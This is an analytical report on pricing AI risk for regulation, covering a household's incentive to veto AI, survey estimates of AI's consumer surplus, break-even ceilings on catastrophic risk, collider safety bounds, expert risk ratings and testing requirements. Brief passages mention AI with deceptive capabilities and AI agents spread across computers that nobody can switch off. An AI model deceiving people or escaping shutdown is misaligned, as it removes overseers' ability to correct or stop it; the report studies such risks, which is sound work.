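People who expect to lose from a technology may also oppose it, even if it would make society richer. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a household that could lose its share of the economy to the owners of AI companies. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not the private stakes that would gain most, so it cannot fully insure itself against this loss.

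In the main example, there is a 1% chance each year of a singularity, a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50%. The household starts with 70% of all consumption. There is a 70% chance that the jump increases its share to 100%, which would more than double its consumption, and a 30% chance that its share halves, which would cut its consumption by 25%. The household can block AI permanently by giving up 1% of its consumption every year.

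On average, the jump would raise the household's consumption by about 72%. But Chen sets the household's relative risk aversion, γ, at 10, so the gamble is as bad for it as a certain loss of about 14%, and it blocks AI. If it could buy the private stakes, it would gain 50% in either case and let development continue.

AI agents generated almost all of the paper from Chen's outline. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen warns that the veto result is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction is impossible. The model gives extinction a welfare of zero, but every level of consumption has negative welfare when γ is above 1, so the household would prefer extinction to survival. With extinction removed from the model, the household in the example still blocks AI.

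However, the household blocks AI only if it is extremely cautious. With γ at 8 and the other assumptions unchanged, it would let AI go ahead. At the main model's γ of 4, it would welcome the gamble even if blocking AI were free. The example shows that a lack of insurance can lead people to reject a gain for society as a whole, but it is weak evidence that this explains actual opposition to AI.

The government could provide the missing insurance by taxing the owners of AI after the jump. Chen assumes that the share of revenue lost to waste rises with the tax rate. In the bad case, a 20% tax that wastes 10% of its revenue restores the household to about its original consumption, so the household has no reason to fear the jump or block it. In a more extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold while the household's share falls to a twentieth of its old level. A 30% tax would then leave the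 household with about 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted.

The household has to decide before it receives any of this money. After the jump, the owners of AI would control most of the economy and might be able to resist the tax. A promise of compensation could change the household's decision only if the household believed that a future government would be strong enough to keep the promise. If a rival country would develop the same AI anyway, blocking it at home might not protect the household's share.

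## Can a benefit-based ceiling limit AI's unmeasured harms?

Surveys now partly measure what AI tools are worth to their users. A regulator who cannot price AI's dangers could use that figure, as Demont and colleagues used growers' gains, to calculate the largest irreversible cost that the benefits justify. No published study appears to have calculated this ceiling, called a MISTIC, for AI, so the one below is an illustration. Rinehart applied option reasoning to AI, but to the question of when legislators should act.

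### What users say AI is worth

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they actually pay. It is a suitable measure for AI chatbots because most users pay little or nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a first estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson. They put the surplus at $97 billion for Americans in 2024, about 14 times four leading companies' US revenue from generative AI that year.

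Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method. They asked each AI user in an online survey whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a payment. A computer picked the payment at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and each person saw only one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then fitted a curve to the answers:

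Share accepting a payment p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a − b ln p))

The median is the payment that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the share who refuse, up to the largest offer:

Mean = ∫₀^500 (1 − share accepting p) dp

In March 2026, the mean value per user was $124.50 a month and the median was $11.48, based on 1,908 usable answers. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure as $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase since then came from new users.

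These totals depend heavily on the $500 limit. About 12% of people refused even that offer, and nobody knows what they would have accepted. The published mean and median imply that b is about 0.4, and when b is below 1, the fitted curve has no finite mean without a limit. A $1,000 limit would raise the mean to about $200 a month and the March total to about $280 billion.

The answers are also hypothetical, since respondents did not have to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any resulting bias probably affects each survey similarly, which would make the trend more reliable than the level. The survey estimates exclude companies' profits, faster scientific discovery, addiction and the loss of human expertise. A MISTIC should start from benefits net of reversible costs, so an analyst would need to add the missing gains and subtract the missing harms.

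### From a yearly benefit to a yearly probability

Take $100 billion a year as a round figure for the benefits and 2 as the hurdle rate. Ignoring any irreversible benefits, the calculation has two steps:

Yearly ceiling = yearly benefits / hurdle rate

Break-even probability = yearly ceiling / size of the loss

The ceiling is $50 billion a year. If the catastrophe is human extinction and the analyst values 8 billion lives at $1 million each, the loss is $8,000 trillion and the break-even probability is about 6 in a million a year. Using Stanford's figure of $183 billion instead of $100 billion raises that probability to about 11 in a million.

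These figures apply to a danger that recurs yearly. If all the danger came from a single release, the ceiling would be $476 billion at the 10.5% discount rate used for sugar beet, which would allow a one-time risk of about 60 in a million.

Forecasts can raise the limit much further. If someone predicts benefits of $11 trillion a year, the break-even probability rises to about 7 in 10,000, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Forecasts of AI's benefits vary widely. Slides from a talk by Collis at Ivey Business School list three forecasts of productivity gains, ranging from Daron Acemoglu's at most 0.71% in total over ten years to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percentage points every year. If output rose in line with productivity, a $30 trillion economy would after ten years produce about $0.2 trillion more a year under Acemoglu's forecast and $4.8 trillion more under Goldman Sachs's.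 An AI company that supplied the forecast could raise the limit on its own product by predicting larger benefits.

The limit depends even more on the price assigned to the harm. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) roughly estimates that 10¹⁷ people could live in future if humanity lasted as long as the Earth. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of lives and the value assigned to each. The higher value, $11.7 million, is the American value of a statistical life.

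| Loss | Value per life | Limit with benefits of $100 billion | Limit with benefits of $11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | $1 million | 5% a year | More than five such losses every year |
| 1 million deaths | $11.7 million | 0.4% a year | 47% a year |
| 8 billion deaths | $1 million | 6 in a million a year | 7 in 10,000 a year |
| 8 billion deaths | $11.7 million | 0.5 in a million a year | 6 in 100,000 a year |
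| 10¹⁷ future lives | $1 million | 5 in 10 trillion a year | 5 in 100 billion a year |

The MISTIC was attractive because it did not require a price for the harm. The first step keeps that advantage, since $50 billion a year is a limit on expected loss whatever the loss may be. But to compare that limit with a probability, a regulator has to supply the size of the loss, so the second step requires the missing price. In the table's first column of limits, the choice of loss changes the result by a factor of 100 billion, while doubling the hurdle rate would only halve it.

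The top right entry also shows why a limit on expected loss is a poor safeguard when benefits are large. Such a limit would permit a technology that killed five million people every year, as long as everyone else gained enough.

### Testing the assumptions

A catastrophe would end the benefits too, but for extinction, counting that loss makes almost no difference to the result. At a 3% discount rate, $100 billion a year forever is worth $3.3 trillion, which is 0.04% of the $8,000 trillion already counted.

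However, it could be a serious mistake to account for this effect with McDonald and Siegel's lower hurdle rate for benefits that may suddenly vanish. That rate would raise the ceiling, but it assumes the benefits could also vanish while the regulator waits. If only the release can cause the catastrophe, waiting prevents it, so the danger should not raise the ceiling.

The harm may also grow with the benefits, for example if the same improvement that helps a chemist design medicines also helps a terrorist design poisons. Suppose AI brings benefits of $100 billion a year and an expected loss of $10 billion, well below the $50 billion ceiling. If the expected loss rises with the square of the benefits, it reaches the ceiling when benefits are $500 billion. At benefits of $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 trillion and the ceiling is $500 billion.

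On the other hand, if the danger comes from the most capable system, a million more people using an older chatbot may add benefits without adding much risk. The regulator should therefore ask what caused the benefits to grow. It should be especially suspicious of dependence, because people who become dependent on a chatbot will demand more money to give it up, and the survey method counts this as a larger benefit.

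Because the MISTIC is incremental, it should also count only the benefit that a new system adds. The survey measured the value of all AI tools together, but a regulator usually decides whether to allow one more. If a new model would raise the $183 billion surplus by 10%, only $18 billion belongs in the calculation, and the limit on extinction risk falls to about 1 in a million a year. Even 10% may be too high, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that many people could switch.

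The hurdle rate is harder to defend than the benefits. Under the earlier assumptions about interest and drift, a rate of 2 corresponds to volatility of about 32%, but there are only three comparable estimates of the surplus, all from a single year. The surplus rose 58% in that year, so projecting that growth forward would give a drift far above the 10.5% required return. The benefits would then have an infinite present value, and the formula for the hurdle rate would no longer work. A longer record might not help much, since chatbots may be a poor guide to far more capable systems.

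Finally, the people who gain are often not the people at risk. Wesseler and colleagues assumed that a regulator would ignore effects beyond its borders, a reasonable simplification for maize. For AI, the $183 billion benefit goes to American users, while the loss counts all 8 billion people worldwide. Counting only the about 340 million American lives would make the calculation consistent and raise the limit from 11 to about 270 in a million a year, but it would ignore almost everyone who could die.

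The gains are uneven among Americans too. The mean value in March was eleven times the median, so a minority of users received most of the measured benefit. A government could tax those who gain most to compensate people who lose their jobs, but not people who die. If every user valued the tools at the median of $11.48 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year, and the limit on extinction risk would be about 1 in a million.

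### How physicists bounded a probability

Even if all these assumptions held, the regulator would still need evidence about the actual harm to compare it with the ceiling. Physicists once found such evidence about a catastrophe that had never happened.

In 1999, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth. In the worst scenario, a collision between gold nuclei would create a negatively charged lump of "strange matter", called a strangelet, which would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until nothing else remained. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on theory.

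Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of those collisions resemble those in the collider. If they produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

Suppose cosmic rays have repeated the collider's entire ten-year programme k times on the Moon, and each programme has a small chance p of causing a catastrophe. The Moon's chance of surviving is about

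e^(−kp)

If k is 100,000 and p is 1 in 1,000, the Moon had practically no chance of surviving, so its survival rules out a danger of this size. But if p is 1 in 100,000, the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving. An analyst can reject a value of p with 95% confidence only if kp is at least about 3, which here means p is at least about 3 in 100,000. The physicists showed that a high risk was incompatible with the Moon's survival, but Kent suspects they overlooked the difference between ruling out a high risk and ruling out a small one. Even a small risk of destroying the Earth matters.

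A group led by Wit Busza derived bounds from the Moon that ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion over ten years, depending on their assumptions. A group led by Arnon Dar used the observed rate of exploding stars and got a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

Kent criticized what the two groups concluded from these numbers. A bound is the largest risk the evidence allows, and the true risk may be zero. He argued that someone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would proceed if the true risk were that high. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million implies 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 implies 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

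He then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which aims to keep the yearly risk of harming a group of perhaps five people below 1 in a million. Scaling that standard up to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

The illustrative AI ceiling for extinction is about six billion times looser than Kent's 10⁻¹⁵. It allows 50,000 expected deaths a year, because $50 billion equals 50,000 lives at $1 million each. The gap arises partly because the ceiling counts benefits, which the radiation standard does not do explicitly. Kent accepts that benefits might justify a looser limit but notes that this would be an argument for taking the risk, not for calling it negligible. The radiation limit may also be strict because meeting it is affordable, which would make it a weak guide to risks that cost more to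 reduce.

Kent's point about bounds is better supported than his choice of limit. Busza's group withdrew its reassuring descriptions after he objected, and its revised paper left the question of acceptable risk to others. But Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised version in 2003. Kent recommended that society agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment and involve experts who have no stake in it.

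Observational bounds also rest on theory, since physicists must assume that strangelets from cosmic rays would behave like those from a collider. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent argues that even a 1-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake. He wants someone assigned to find flaws in the safety case. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Frank Wilczek argued that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions.

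A small chance that the argument for a risk bound is wrong can matter more than the bound itself. Suppose an argument bounds the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds 1 in 10 million to the overall risk, a hundred times the stated bound.

AI has no long natural record like the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, which was used to bound the risk from particle colliders. People have used chatbots widely for about four years, and four years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 53%. Ruling out a yearly risk above 6 in a million with the same confidence would take about 480,000 years without a catastrophe. AI systems also change every few months, so a year without a catastrophe under one system is weak evidence about its successor.

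### What experts believe

If no natural event has tested a danger, a regulator can ask people who study it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from earlier lists. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, they saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

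For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. If governments and companies took no further precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" precautions, that figure fell to about 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher.

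These percentages are much higher than the limits for extinction, but they are for a different event. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. If the catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $4.7 billion a year, far below the illustrative $50 billion ceiling. If it kills a million people and each life is valued at $1 million, the expected loss is $47 billion a year, just below the ceiling. At $11.7 million per life, it is $553 billion, about eleven times the ceiling. The same expert estimate can therefore support release or delay depending on how the harm is priced, and the MISTIC was supposed to make that pricing unnecessary.

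The probabilities are uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that specialists often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and all of them rated only risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried. The 24 figures also cannot be added, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

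Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of a much larger catastrophe, such as one that kills 800 million people, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. At $1 million per life, this implies an expected loss of $16 billion to $560 billion a year over five years. The ceiling falls within that range, so these forecasts do not show whether the expected loss exceeds it either.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. If experts formed their beliefs by reading the same weak papers, their agreement adds little evidence. But the risk could still be high even if the arguments for it are unsupported. The review also covers only papers indexed by September 2024 and leaves out the reports and preprints where much of the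 debate takes place.

Expert judgment may be more useful for helping a regulator choose which dangers to test first, since that requires only a rough ranking. Saeri's experts, for example, considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and governments.

### Thresholds for society

Another approach is to look for signs that AI is pushing society towards irreversible harm. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) introduced "Silicon Boundaries" for this purpose. The idea comes from planetary boundaries, limits environmental scientists have proposed for pressures such as carbon dioxide and fresh water use.

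*Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability* (Thomä and Caldecott) groups more than thirty possible boundaries into nine categories, including trust in information, mental health, financial stability and security. None of the boundaries has a threshold yet. One of the most relevant to irreversible harm covers the use of AI systems that nobody can switch off, such as agents spread across computers with no central control.

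Like the safe minimum standard, Thomä and Caldecott's Silicon Boundary starts with something to preserve. But they define the boundary as the point at which AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. Finding that point would require the missing price of AI's harms, and they acknowledge that nobody knows where total costs begin to exceed benefits.

They could avoid this problem by defining each boundary as the level at which recovery becomes difficult, then separately considering the cost of staying below it. That would still be hard, because social thresholds move. Jakob Thomä notes that strong institutions can push a boundary further away and weak ones can bring it closer. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore be too strict in some countries and too loose in others.

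For reversible harms, a break-even test can already help by showing how large the harm would have to be to cancel the benefit. Thomä and Caldecott put mental health costs at about 2% of US output, or roughly $600 billion a year, but do not say how much of that is due to AI. If AI tools caused about 30% of it, the cost would cancel the $183 billion consumer surplus. Researchers could study whether the true share is close to that, for example by comparing people who gain access to a chatbot at different times.

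Oxford's three-year programme includes work on indicators, causes and expert scoring. Expert scores alone would have the same weaknesses as the survey of 272 experts.

### Testing precautions instead of the technology

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, examine which methods can assess AI regulation when its costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm might be close to existential. They discuss break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle. They favour erring on the side of caution and recommend treating regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon as it learns more.

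This changes the question from how much danger AI's benefits can justify to whether a particular precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a testing requirement costs $5 billion a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $1 million, the requirement breaks even when the original chance is 1% a year. It would still be worthwhile if the experts' 4.7% estimate for dangerous capabilities were more than four times too high. At $11.7 million per life, the break-even chance is below 0.1%.

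The regulator still has to price lives and estimate how well the tests work. But AI's benefits now matter only as far as testing reduces or delays them, so a larger forecast of AI's total value does not automatically justify more risk. Two people who disagree about whether AI is worth its risks might still agree that this requirement is worth $5 billion.

Gibson and Tang's other recommendation, to monitor how well regulation works and reopen decisions, depends on collecting the right evidence. To evaluate the testing requirement, a regulator could plant known faults in AI systems and record how many the tests detect. If the tests detect one fault in ten, they are unlikely to halve the danger, and the regulator should improve or replace them.
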